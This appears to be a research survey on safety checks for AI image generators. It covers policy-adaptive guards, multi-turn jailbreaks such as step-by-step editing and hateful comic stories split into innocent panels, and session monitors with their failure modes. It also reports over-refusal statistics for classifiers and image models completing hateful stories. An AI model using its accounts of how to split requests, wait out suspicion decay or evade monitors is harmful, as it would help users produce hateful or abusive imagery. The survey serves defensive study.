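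Over-refusal is the larger problem. In *When the Editing Intent Is Split*, Ye, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that restating the whole edit raised the rejection rate for harmful requests divided between text and images to 93.1%, from 68.4% with an earlier check. However, this method accepted only 11 of 100 benign requests. A more relaxed criterion accepted 60 of them and rejected 66.8% of the harmful requests.

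A developer who restates edits still has to choose a threshold, and should test it on harmless edits before letting it block anything. If a restatement raises doubts, the system could send the request to a slower check. In a chat product, it could also show the restatement to the user and ask whether it is correct, so that a user who has been misunderstood can correct it without guessing which word caused the trouble. Someone with bad intent could lie, so the answer should help the system understand the request but not override the policy.

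### Applying different policies to the same image

Policies differ between products, so even a perfect description of the result is not enough to decide whether to allow it. Some guards therefore take a written policy as input along with each image, and a company can update that policy, as OpenAI does with its Safety Reasoner. *SafeVision* (2025), for example, describes a guard that accepts new categories of harm in its prompt.

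Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tested how well such guards follow a change of policy. They took about 60 unsafe images and used an image editor to make a safe copy of each, changing as little as possible, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. People then labelled every image under five written policies, ranging from one that allowed everything to one that prohibited even a couple embracing.

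Training a guard on one policy often made it worse at applying the others. A model fine-tuned on the most permissive policy, which allowed everything, called every image safe. This is unsurprising, since that policy gave it no examples of unsafe images. Training on the strictest policy was a fairer test. It raised the model's combined precision and recall score on that policy from 70.3 to 84.4 out of 100. But accuracy under the most permissive policy fell from 47.5% to 40.7%, because the model wrongly flagged more acceptable images.

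Piao and colleagues tried to solve this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right verdict under the policy it is given. Their best version scored 49.4 across the five policies, compared with 48.7 for the original model. On a set of about 120 images, that difference is too small to show a real improvement. Another version scored 72.2 on UnsafeBench, compared with 41.7 for the original model. The training clearly helped the guard recognise harmful images, but there is little evidence that it helped the guard follow a new policy.

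A later test supports this conclusion. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 265 images with several policies, nearly always including some that allow the image and some that prohibit it. A guard gets credit on the main measure only when it judges the same image correctly under both an allowing and a prohibiting policy. A guard that gives the same verdict under every policy scores zero, while random guessing would score about 25%.

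| Guard | Overall accuracy | Correct under both policies | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piao and colleagues' guard | 53.4% | 4.0% | 0.15 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% | 0.16 s |

The guard from Piao and colleagues hardly ever changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. The general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google did much better but still failed on about half of the pairs. Models generally handled nudity and violence better than privacy, regulated goods or text within images, where a decision can depend on a small detail and a precise exception.

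The researchers' own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, did best overall and was fast enough to run on every request. They trained it on matched examples in which one policy allowed an image and another prohibited it, and rewarded it for giving the image a higher risk score under the prohibiting policy. Removing this part of the training reduced its average score for precision and recall from 76.9 to 59.2. Its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 69.9% on policies unlike those it had trained on, while Gemini 3 Flash, which is slower, reached 78.3%. A company with unusual rules might therefore prefer Gemini 3 Flash, or train PolicyShiftGuard-7B on its own examples.

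These guards judge a single image against a policy and do not consider an editing instruction. Yang and colleagues suggest combining such a guard with a check on intent, so that the system can block edits that increase harm and allow those that reduce it. A developer could adapt Song and colleagues' matched training for this. For example, the developer could pair the same photograph of an injured man with a request to blur the wound and a request to make it bloodier, and train the check to score the second request as riskier.

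## Why checks on single steps miss what a sequence adds up to

A check that evaluates the picture and the instruction together still covers only one request at a time, but splitting a forbidden request into small steps doesn't necessarily defeat it. Suppose a policy forbids a certain kind of picture and the output check reliably recognises it. The check uses only the final image, so two sessions that end in the same picture get the same verdict, whether they took one turn or ten.

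Splitting a request across turns mainly weakens the prompt check, because no single prompt describes the whole picture. If splitting made that check useless and changed nothing else, the share of violating images missed in OpenAI's instant-mode test of Images 2.0 would rise from 3.9% to 12.7%. The system would still block about seven in eight violating images.

A sequence of requests therefore helps a user get past the checks only under certain conditions. The output check may be poor at recognising meaning that comes from a combination of elements. The harm may lie in a set of pictures rather than any single one, or it may depend on facts from earlier turns. The system may judge each change but not their combined effect. Or the user may be able to keep trying.

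### How much a sequence adds by itself

UniSAFE, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, compares requesting harmful pictures in a single text prompt with requesting the same pictures over four turns, in which the system generates a picture and then edits it three times. The table shows how often the results were harmful.

| System | Single text request | Four turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 31.3% |
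| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 53.9% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 17.4% |

Using four turns increased harmful results by about 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 10 for Gemini, but reduced them for all eight open models that could do both tasks (three are in the table). The open models generally attempt whatever they are asked, so a sequence had no check to get past, and each extra turn gave the model another chance to get the picture wrong.

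The increases for the two commercial systems may understate what a sequence can add, because Lee and colleagues also wrote their single text requests to sound fairly ordinary, so that a simple filter would not reject them. GPT-5 and Gemini would probably have refused blunt requests more often, which would have made the increases larger.

### Meaning that comes from a combination

An open umbrella in a living room suggests that the roof leaks, though neither the umbrella nor the room suggests this alone. A classifier can recognise both without having learned what they imply together.

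Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, tested filters on this kind of picture. They chose 51 pairs of concepts that are acceptable separately but can convey something harmful together, and generated the images with the open model FLUX.1. The filters that examined only the image caught between 0% and 52.9% of the harmful ones. The filter that caught none was Stable Diffusion's, which is designed to detect sexually explicit pictures. Most of the Hugging Face Spaces that had any output check relied on that filter.

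A filter that read the prompt had a higher recall, 83.1%, because the prompt named both concepts. But its reported precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 35% of the acceptable cases, which would be too many for automatic blocking. Combining it with the best image filter raised recall to 92.1% and left the false-positive rate about the same.

Training the filters on examples helped, but less with combinations missing from the training data. One image filter's recall rose from 21.5% to 90.6% on pairs of concepts it had been trained on, but only to 68.3% on new pairs. A second filter's recall rose from 24.7% to 84.9% on familiar pairs and to 69.9% on new ones. Developers can therefore train a filter on the combinations they think of, but new ones arise whenever a meme or a political event gives two ordinary things a joint meaning.

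All of these images came from single requests, so the weakness doesn't depend on a sequence. A sequence can make it worse by spreading the concepts over several instructions, so that the prompt check never receives a sentence naming both. But editing also gives the model more chances to get the picture wrong. When GPT-Image-2 received both concepts in one prompt, 84% of its pictures showed both and conveyed the harmful meaning. When it had to add one concept to a picture of the other, only 30% did, largely because just 41% of the edited pictures showed both concepts. Of the edited pictures that did show both, 73% were harmful. Poor editing therefore provides some accidental protection, which will shrink as editors improve.

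These rates depend on an automatic judge that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves. Some of their 51 combinations are also closer to innuendo than to anything a usage policy clearly forbids, so a developer might reasonably allow some of the pictures they count as failures.

### Harm in a set of acceptable pictures

Suppose one drawing shows an empty biscuit tin and another shows a dog with crumbs on its nose. Neither drawing alone shows who ate the biscuits, but a reader who sees them in order will infer that the dog did.

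A better classifier for single pictures would not help detect meaning that comes only from the sequence, because each drawing is acceptable on its own. The check has to receive the whole set, in order. A GIF that violates policy only through its movement presents the same problem within a single file.

The thinking mode in Images 2.0 can generate several images from one prompt, so a user can make a set in a single turn. In its card for Images 2.5, OpenAI describes an output check on "the final output image", and its published test counts results by prompt. A test of this kind could record every panel of a hateful comic strip as a success if each panel were acceptable on its own.

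### Facts from an earlier turn

Some rules depend on where a picture came from. Suppose the picture-book writer asks for a page with a cartoon girl holding the lantern. The writer might have invented the girl, or the model might have based her on the photograph of the writer's daughter. The two pages could look identical, but rules about real children may apply only to the one based on the photograph. An output check that receives only the page cannot tell which rules apply, even if it is good at recognising faces.

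The system had this fact when the writer uploaded the photograph. It can keep the fact by labeling the session or every picture derived from the upload. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 by tightening its restrictions whenever a real person's image was in context. Images 2.5 analyzes pictures and prompts together, which should help while the photograph is still among the inputs. Once the model works only from its own drawing, there is no photograph to analyze.

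A label can also get lost when one company's application uses another company's model. If the application sends each request in a session as a separate call, only the application has a record that the session began with a photograph of a real child, so it would have to pass that information on or enforce the rule itself.

Labeling each derived picture would burden honest users less than labeling the whole session. The writer could then draw a page with only the hedgehog under the ordinary rules, even though the photograph appeared earlier in the conversation.

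### Small changes that add up

Suppose a museum allows its staff to brighten a scanned painting by up to 10%. An assistant brightens the latest version by 5%, ten times in a row. A check that compares each version with the one before will approve every step, although the last version is 63% brighter than the scan. Comparing each version with the original instead would lead the check to reject the second step, when the total reaches 10.25%.

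Judging only the harm an edit adds works for a single edit, such as cropping a war photograph, but it becomes risky if the system starts from scratch at every turn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten edits together would do 99 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Elkan's rule then puts the refusal threshold at 1%. If each edit adds a tenth of the harm and the system counts only that tenth, the threshold at each turn rises to about 9%. The system would then allow every edit from a user whose requests carry a 5% risk, although it would have refused the same changes in a single request.

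Image quality researchers have seen a harmless version of this problem, in which small unwanted changes build up as a model keeps editing its own output. *ACEdit* (2026), a paper on keeping long series of edits stable, notes that the usual tests chain only three to five edits, too few for this drift to develop. Its own test uses 252 series of ten edits on real photographs. A safety test that stops after three turns could miss harm that builds up gradually for the same reason.

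Quality researchers have also used a model to judge the cumulative effect of edits. *MTEdit* (2026) gives a model the first image, the current image and all the instructions so far to measure whether the editor has preserved what it should. The instructions are included because the user asked for some of the changes. A safety check could use the same three inputs, but it would also have to judge the current image on its own, because the first image may already have been unacceptable.

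### Another attempt at the same step

Repeated attempts can get past a check that makes occasional mistakes because only one has to succeed, as the arithmetic of thresholds showed. A photographer takes thirty shots of a group for the same reason, to get one in which nobody is blinking.

Although each turn gives the checks another chance to refuse, a user who splits up a request for a forbidden picture loses only one step to a refusal if they can return to the last accepted picture. The user also learns from the refusal which step to change, whereas after a refusal of a single long prompt they would have to guess which part caused it.

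### Fifty-five hateful stories

Research on multi-turn circumvention first studied attacks that build up to a single final picture. *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) reported that gradual editing could defeat the safeguards of four image services, since superseded, in more than 60% of cases. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the memory that helps an image system follow a conversation can also make its safeguards easier to bypass.

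*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studies sets of pictures. Propagandists used such sets long before AI, and the paper cites illustrated children's books from Nazi Germany. A book like that once took an illustrator to draw, but an image model that keeps its characters consistent can now produce the pages in minutes.

The researchers started with 4,151 public posts from a politics board on the anonymous forum 4chan, collected over two weeks in March 2026. Two annotators independently picked out the posts that told a story whose point depended on how its parts related, which left 217. The researchers kept the 64 that conveyed something hateful or harmful about a social group or vulnerable population, then removed nine that involved the sexual exploitation of children. Of the remaining 55 stories, 22 targeted Black people, 12 East Asians, 9 Jewish people and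 3 Muslims. Four had other targets, and five were cruel distortions of children's tales.

The research team adapted each story into two to five panels, each meant to look ordinary by itself. They wrote every story in English and Chinese and in three visual styles, one photorealistic and two based on well-known cartoons, which gave 330 versions. They ran each version three times on each of five image models, or 4,950 sessions in total. Each model kept the earlier prompts and pictures in its context. If a model refused a panel, the team resent the same request once. If that failed too, they counted the whole story as a failure.

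Two annotators judged whether the pictures in each completed story were hateful when taken together, and a third settled disagreements. The last column of the table combines the failures with these judgments to give the share of all 990 sessions per model that ended in a hateful story.

| Model | Sessions that failed | Hateful, English | Hateful, Chinese | Hateful, all completed | Hateful, all sessions |
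|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.2% | 96.9% | 64.3% | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 5.6% | 97.0% | 98.7% | 97.9% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 4.5% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 94.1% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 5.1% | 99.0% | 66.1% | 82.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 6.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 92.9% |

Between 2.2% and 6.2% of sessions failed, but these failures are weak evidence that a system detected what a story meant, because some were technical errors and harmless sessions also fail. Yang and colleagues measured wrong refusal rates of 0.7% and 3.6% per edit on ordinary photographs. At those rates, between 2% and 10% of harmless three-step sessions would fail without a retry. Leng and colleagues later made harmless counterparts of the stories to test detectors, but they do not report how often the image models refused these counterparts. Without that comparison,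 it is unclear whether the models refused the hateful stories more often than harmless ones.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT-Image-1.5 appeared safer overall than the other models because they rendered Chinese text poorly. In English, both produced hateful stories about as often as the newer models. In Chinese, they often garbled the writing on signs and in speech bubbles, so stories that depended on those words no longer conveyed their hateful message, and annotators correctly marked them as safe. This effect had disappeared in the newer models from both companies.

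Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with combinations in a single picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4 did not produce the harmful combination in 59% of cases, compared with under 2% for the much more capable FLUX.1. But when Stable Diffusion drew both concepts, only 15% of the images lacked the harmful meaning. A developer who tests a weak model and finds few violations should therefore check whether the model can draw the acceptable counterparts before attributing the result to safeguards.

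The lettering result also raises doubt about whether every panel was harmless on its own. If garbled words in one panel could make a story harmless, that panel must have carried much of the meaning. The annotators judged whole stories, and the study reports no human verdicts on separate panels. A better single-image check that read the text closely might therefore have caught some of these cases. For stories in which every panel is acceptable, only a check on the accumulated session or the finished set could work, and the study's own monitor of accumulated prompts caught most of them.

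The annotators agreed on 95.2% of the stories, but chance alone would produce high agreement. About 92% of the completed stories were labeled "hateful", so two people applying that label at random, at that rate, would agree about 85% of the time. The annotators had also seen definitions and examples of the kind of meaning they were looking for. A reader without that preparation might miss the point of some of the pictures, although the intended audience for such material probably would not.

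The 4,950 sessions are all versions of 55 stories, so they don't count as 4,950 independent pieces of evidence. The difference between 97.9% and 99.0% is weak evidence of which model is safer. The much larger finding, that all five models completed nearly every story, does not depend on such small differences.

The researchers chose stories that worked as sequences and wrote the prompts themselves. The results therefore show how reliably a model draws a prepared story of this kind, but not how many people attempt one or how often an untrained person would succeed. The researchers also did not request the same stories in a single prompt, so the study cannot show how much the separate turns contributed. UniSAFE made that comparison for single final pictures and found only modest increases from separate turns in the commercial systems.

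Leng and colleagues called the image models directly through their APIs, with default settings. In ChatGPT, the chat model receives the conversation as it develops, so it might have recognised some of these stories and declined them. It might also have missed them if it treated each new panel as an ordinary request for the next page of a comic.

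## Monitoring the whole session

A session monitor can catch a hateful comic whose panels each look acceptable, because it evaluates the current turn together with the earlier ones.

The information a monitor needs depends on the rule it enforces. Judging a comic requires all the panels, or the prompts behind them, in sequence. Catching small edits that add up to a violation requires the first picture and the latest one. Applying the rules on real children may require only a label recording that a character came from an uploaded photograph. Whoever holds this history has to run the monitor, and that may be an application's developer rather than the company behind the image model.

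A monitor that runs before the next picture is generated can prevent it, but can use only the prompts and the earlier pictures. Checking the finished picture before the user sees it provides better evidence, but wastes the computation whenever the picture is blocked. A review after the session can take hours and involve a person, but by then the user has every picture.

The monitor can stop one turn, end the session or pass the case to a slower check or a human reviewer. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) recommends a more gradual response for text chatbots. The system first warns the user and asks what they intend. If the risk continues, it adds steps such as a confirmation, then switches to a stricter model, and finally ends the session. Image editors have good reason to do the same, because ending a session disrupts an honest user's work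 more than refusing one turn. The picture-book writer, for example, would lose the conversation that keeps her hedgehog looking the same from page to page.

### Adding up risk scores

The simplest session monitor keeps a running total. An ordinary check gives each turn a risk score, r(t), and the monitor adds it to a reduced version of the previous total:

R(t) = k × R(t − 1) + r(t)

The number k, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old total carries over. Suppose every turn scores 0.2, too little for a refusal by itself, and the monitor acts when the total reaches 0.6.

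| Turn | Total with k = 0.8 | Total with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

With k = 0.8, the monitor acts at the fifth turn, but with k = 0.5 it never acts, however long the session lasts. If every turn scores r, the total levels off at r / (1 − k), which is 1.0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Choosing k = 0.8 therefore means stopping every sufficiently long session whose turns keep scoring above 0.12. If each turn scores 0.13, the monitor acts on the twelfth turn.

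Suppose someone is drawing a harmless horror comic, with a little blood and a menacing shadow on each page, and every page also scores 0.2. The monitor with k = 0.8 stops the comic at page five. Lowering k to 0.5 allows the comic but also allows the session that the monitor was meant to catch. No choice of k or threshold can separate two sessions with the same scores, so adding up scores cannot replace assessing the content of the session as a whole.

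How a monitor combines scores still matters. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, argues that averaging works poorly for text conversations because it ignores persistence, so twenty turns that each score 0.5 get the same result as one. His formula starts with the highest score of any turn and adds up to 0.45, depending on the share of turns that raised any suspicion. Four turns at 0.5 then score 0.95, while a single such turn among four scores about 0.61, so a threshold of 0.7 blocks only the persistent conversation.

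The formula caught 534 of 588 attack conversations (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless ones (1.2%). Corll assembled most of the attacks from sentences in the categories his filter searches for, which probably inflated the recall. The false alarms came from roleplay, creative writing with authority figures and discussions of what AI can do. The formula caught none of the attacks in two other collections, where the attacks used innocuous language throughout.

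Corll's formula also adds 0.7, enough to block a conversation by itself, when a user keeps sending nearly identical messages. Such repetition may be a reasonable sign of a retried attack in a text chat, but this would be a bad rule for an image editor, where people resend almost the same prompt to fix errors such as a hand with six fingers.

*SafeDream* (2026), also about text, describes a running score that subtracts the average for harmless conversations at every turn and never falls below zero. This keeps ordinary sessions near zero instead of letting their scores slowly build up. A comics application could use a higher baseline than a general photo editor to avoid flagging the horror comic, but it would then also miss an abusive session with the same scores. More usefully, *SafeDream* defines a grey zone below the alarm level, in which the system examines the conversation more closely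 before deciding, so the score is only needed to select sessions for this slower check.

The running total fails to trigger the slower check when every turn looks ordinary. Each prompt for the hateful image stories would probably have scored close to zero on its own. At 0.02 a turn and k = 0.8, the total never exceeds 0.1, which is too low for the slower check to run.

Mishra and colleagues also studied text conversations, comparing adding up signals with reading the conversation. They generated 1,200 eight-turn conversations. Half built up to something harmful, and the rest were harmless counterparts on matching topics. One monitor combined three signals: how far the conversation had moved from its starting topic, how much sensitive information had accumulated, and whether the chatbot was refusing less often. It ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 59.8% of the time (guessing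 would give 50%). Set to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it would have flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, read the full transcripts and separated the two groups perfectly. This suggests that the test was easy for a model that can read the conversations, since the researchers built them from templates, but the weighted sum still nearly failed it.

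### Reading the story

Leng and colleagues ran the closest test of this for images, using the stories they had adapted from forum posts. They collected 969 sets of pictures that human annotators had judged hateful and 990 harmless sets. Each harmless story was a close copy of a hateful one, so a detector could not succeed just by identifying the kinds of people shown. In one pair, the setting and the children stayed the same, but a hostile adult became friendly and made a different closing remark.

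The researchers tested existing detectors on the finished sets, then built their own. Some detectors received the panels joined into one tall image, others received them separately, and a few were tested both ways. For those few, the table gives the results from the format with the higher recall.

| Detector | What it received | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Finished set | 0.0% | 0.0% |
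| Llama Guard 4 | Finished set | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Finished set | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q16 | Finished set | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Finished set | 51.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Finished set | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after training | Finished set | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describing first | Finished set | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| Session monitor | First image and all prompts | 92.6% | 0.0% |
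| Session monitor | All prompts | 97.3% | 1.82% |

The first four detectors are dedicated safety tools, and the best of them missed nearly two-thirds of the hateful stories. OpenAI's low score is unsurprising because its service checks only text for hate, not pictures. The two general-purpose models did better, presumably because they can follow a story more easily.

Asking Gemini to describe the whole story before judging it raised recall from 66.7% to 80.2% on the joined images and cut false alarms from 3.1% to 0.3%. This required no training, only a longer answer. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 400 labelled sets raised its recall from 25.9% to 78.9%, but false alarms rose from 0.4% to 5.9%. The improvement extended to the 25 stories excluded from training, where recall was 76.7% and false alarms were 7.1%.

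Before each new panel, the session monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, receives every prompt so far, in order. If it judges that the prompts are hateful when taken together, the system blocks the request and ends the session. Leng and colleagues used a separate model because an image generator judged its own sessions poorly. When they asked one to judge 100 sets, it was right only 68% of the time, partly because it often responded by generating another image.

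The test of the prompt-only monitor was much smaller than the others. The monitor read only words, so changing the picture style or image model did not create new test cases. The test used 110 hateful and 110 harmless stories, from 55 originals of each kind, each in two languages. The monitor caught 107 of the hateful stories and wrongly stopped two of the harmless ones. With only 110 harmless stories, the true false-positive rate on stories like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 6%.

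In the other test, the user supplied the first picture, as people do when they want to keep a character or continue editing a photograph. The prompts may then leave out something that only the picture shows. The monitor received the picture and the prompts at every turn, and caught 92.6% of the 969 hateful stories without stopping any of the 990 harmless ones. These are still versions of 55 stories, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be with 990 unrelated stories.

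The same model performed better when it read the prompts than when it examined the finished pictures. Users state in their prompts what a viewer has to infer from the pictures, such as who a character is meant to be. A user who knew about the monitor could describe the scenes less plainly, and the researchers did not test users who did this. In real use, the prompt-only monitor would probably lose some of its advantage over one that also examines the pictures.

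Stopping a story before its last panel also leaves the user with the earlier panels, and they may be able to draw the missing one elsewhere. Leng and colleagues do not report at which turn the monitor usually acted. The turn matters because a monitor that acts early has less evidence, but a two-panel story stopped at the second prompt is already half finished.

### False alarms in ordinary sessions

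Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attempt at a hateful story. Among 10,000 sessions, a monitor that matched the prompt-only results would correctly stop about one and wrongly stop about 182. By the cost rule, ending a session on that evidence alone makes sense only if a completed hateful story does more than about 190 times as much harm as ending an innocent session. Some stories might, but a developer would have trouble defending the decision to the customers whose sessions were wrongly stopped.

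The false-alarm rate could be far lower on ordinary traffic, because the harmless stories were deliberately similar to hateful ones, whereas most people are making logos, birthday cards and pictures of kitchens. If the monitor wrongly stopped only 0.05% of ordinary sessions, it would raise about five false alarms for each hateful story.

It could also be higher for some users. The test stories had only two to five panels, and a monitor that rechecks the session at every turn has many more chances to make a mistake over forty turns. Ordinary traffic also includes material that the test left out, such as political satire, lessons about the Holocaust and comics in which a bigot is punished. In these, the hateful character may appear for several turns before the story makes clear that he is in the wrong.

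A threshold chosen on a test set can perform badly on ordinary conversations. Mishra and colleagues trained two small models to judge text sessions and set each model's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful conversations in an expanded version of their benchmark. At those thresholds, one model flagged 80% of a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and the other flagged all of them.

The researchers then reset the thresholds using 1,000 ordinary conversations. One model now flagged none of them and still caught every harmful session in the benchmark, while the other caught only 64%. The false-positive rate of zero is somewhat optimistic because it was measured on the same conversations used to set the threshold. But developers can easily copy the method by running a new monitor on real sessions, without letting it block anything, and choosing the threshold from the results.

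Harmful sessions can differ from the test set as well. One model, trained on an earlier version of the benchmark, ranked attacks written by people above harmless chats 92% of the time. With a threshold chosen using its synthetic training data, it caught only 21% of them.

If a slower second check wrongly confirmed 2% of the 182, about four innocent sessions would remain for each hateful one. More would remain if both checks tend to misread the same sessions. A person reviewing all 182 at a minute each would need about three hours.

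### A verdict between allowing and refusing

A model that reads the whole session can also consider an innocent explanation for it. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a text chatbot to do this before every answer. The chatbot lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation, then writes and scores the best case that the user means well and the best case that they do not. Based on these, it answers normally, answers with caution or declines.

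The training data included 600 conversations on sensitive but harmless subjects, so that the model would not learn to treat a sensitive subject as a warning sign. With this defence, 14.5% of attempts succeeded across seven methods of multi-turn attack, compared with 31.4% for the best alternative defence and 74.9% with no defence. The chatbot complied with 93.3% of harmless requests on tests designed to provoke over-refusal, and these requests are harder than most.

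For images, the cautious answer would be a safe completion. A monitor unsure about a war comic could allow the next page but leave out the close-up of the wound. This works well for gore and nudity, which can usually be drawn in a milder way, but less well for hateful stories, because the panel that completes the hateful message may already look mild.

### Suspicion that outlasts its cause

A monitor that carries scores forward from earlier turns also carries forward any scoring errors. Suppose the picture-book writer's turns usually score 0.1, but the photograph of her daughter scores 0.5 at the second turn. With k = 0.8, her total rises to 0.58, just under the threshold of 0.6. At the third turn she asks for warmer light in the lantern. The request scores 0.15, which is harmless alone, but it raises the total to 0.61, so the monitor stops her and she can't tell that the photograph was the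 reason.

*THRD* (2026) describes a defence for text systems that, after one refusal, refuses every later turn without evaluating it. The reasoning is that once a conversation looks malicious, later turns are probably part of the same attack, and evaluating them would give the attacker more chances. This reasoning is sound if the first refusal was correct.

Ending the session after the first refusal is a poor rule for image editing, where many first refusals are wrong. If 3.6% of harmless edits are wrongly refused, an honest user who attempts ten edits loses about 1.8 of them on average under this rule, five times as many as without it. This assumes that the mistakes are independent.

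Letting the suspicion score decay over the session helps. If the score is multiplied by k = 0.8 each turn, a high score loses half its weight in about three turns and nine-tenths in about ten. But the decay applies equally to a misread holiday photo and a real warning sign, and a patient user can wait for the score to fall.

A better approach is to record the reason for the suspicion, so that the system can withdraw the suspicion when the reason no longer applies. If the writer removes the photograph and returns to a page that never used it, the monitor should subtract the points the photograph added. If she explains that the girl is her daughter, the monitor can take that explanation into account, although it cannot verify it and the rules on children's photographs still apply. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) introduces a checklist-based test of whether text chatbots become helpful again after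 a user clarifies a harmless purpose. An image version could check whether the system allows the next edit after a mistaken refusal.

### Delay and privacy

Over ten turns, a monitor that rereads the whole session at every turn processes 55 prompts instead of ten. Prompts are short, so this is manageable, but processing 55 pictures would take much more compute. For most edits, keeping all the prompts, the uploads, the first picture and the latest one would be a reasonable compromise, though a monitor checking a comic needs every panel.

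For text, Mishra and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o-mini takes one to three seconds to judge a transcript. An image system could hide most of this delay by generating the picture while the monitor checks the transcript, and withholding it until the check is finished. The company would then pay to generate some pictures that it blocks. Simpler signals can also be slow. The three signals in Mishra and colleagues' weighted sum took 73 milliseconds a turn in an eight-turn conversation but 1.7 seconds a turn in a 128-turn one, because the program recalculated them from the start of the conversation at every turn.

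A session monitor also requires the system to keep material it could otherwise discard. An editing session may include photographs of relatives, identity documents and drafts the user deleted on purpose. Many of the people in those photographs never agreed to have their images uploaded or kept. If the monitor is another company's model, as it would be for most small developers, the whole session goes to that company at every turn.

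Developers can keep the monitor while storing less user data. Once a check has examined a photograph, the system can often replace it with a label. It can also delete the monitor's copy of the session soon after the session ends, unless a serious flag needs review. However, an appeal is hard to judge fairly if the system has kept only the label and the reviewer can't see the photograph.

### Review after the session

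OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes a slower form of monitoring, but gives details only for biological misuse. Reasoning models with advanced biological knowledge search conversations for signs of misuse, and human reviewers work alongside them. The image monitor's findings feed into this search, so OpenAI can consider a worrying diagram together with worrying text questions when deciding whether to suspend an account.

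In the card, OpenAI also mentions broader monitoring during and after generation, and several layers of evaluation for higher-risk categories involving minors. It does not say there how many earlier turns the live monitor receives, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would recognise a story like those in Leng and colleagues' test while the user was generating it.

Delayed review suits biological misuse because a dangerous project usually takes many steps, and suspending the account may interrupt it. A sexualised picture of a classmate causes harm as soon as someone sends it, so delayed review comes too late to prevent that.

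### Between sessions, accounts and tools

A monitor that covers only the current session loses its earlier evidence when the user starts a new one. *Magnet* (2026) argues that this is the main weakness of misuse detection for text models. In its tests, monitors that judged each session separately failed because no single session revealed the goal. *Magnet* recommends tracking what a user has gradually enabled a system to produce, rather than inferring intent from each conversation. It also found that condensing a history into a single measure worked poorly, because unrelated material could hide the relevant part.

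Monitors can link separate sessions at scale. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor designed to catch people misusing text-based AI agents for cyberattacks. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. The system then groups requests with similar meaning, including those from different accounts. Once a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

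In simulated traffic with 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, this monitor caught 65.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. About 99% of requests had almost no added delay because the language model rarely had to run. Outdated suspicion was a problem here too, because an early version kept ambiguous requests from other users in memory too long and produced many false alarms.

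Image editing would make that problem worse. When a picture goes viral, thousands of people may ask for the same thing on the same day, as they did with Ghibli-style portraits. A monitor that treats similarity across accounts as a warning would group them. Linking one user's sessions is easier to justify than linking different users' sessions, and would be enough to follow a picture-book project over a week. But it requires the company to keep a longer record of everyone.

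A company can't monitor what a user does in a competitor's tool. When the user uploads a picture there, the competitor doesn't see the prompts and earlier versions that might have explained it. Provenance marks can give the competitor a little information about where the picture came from. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, and embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, in the picture itself. The watermark is useful because metadata can be lost when a website or app saves a new copy of the file. OpenAI acknowledges that there is "no single solution to provenance".

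A second tool can use the mark to identify a picture that an AI system produced or edited, but not to determine what the user asked for, whether the first company refused the next step, or whether the session began with a photograph of a real person. A retouched photo of a real woman and a portrait of an invented one may carry the same mark, so a system should not relax its rules on real people just because a picture is marked. Open models running on someone's own computer may not add a mark.

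If a user generates a story's panels in several tools, the social network where they post the story may be the first company to receive all the panels. The network doesn't have the prompts, so it would need a detector that works on the finished set of panels. The best such detector in Leng and colleagues' test missed about one hateful story in five.

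## Measuring missed harm and over-refusal

An error rate depends on the test's design. Testers have to choose what counts as one case, which outcomes to record and who decides whether an image violates the policy. Two careful teams can choose differently and publish very different rates for the same system.

### What counts as one case

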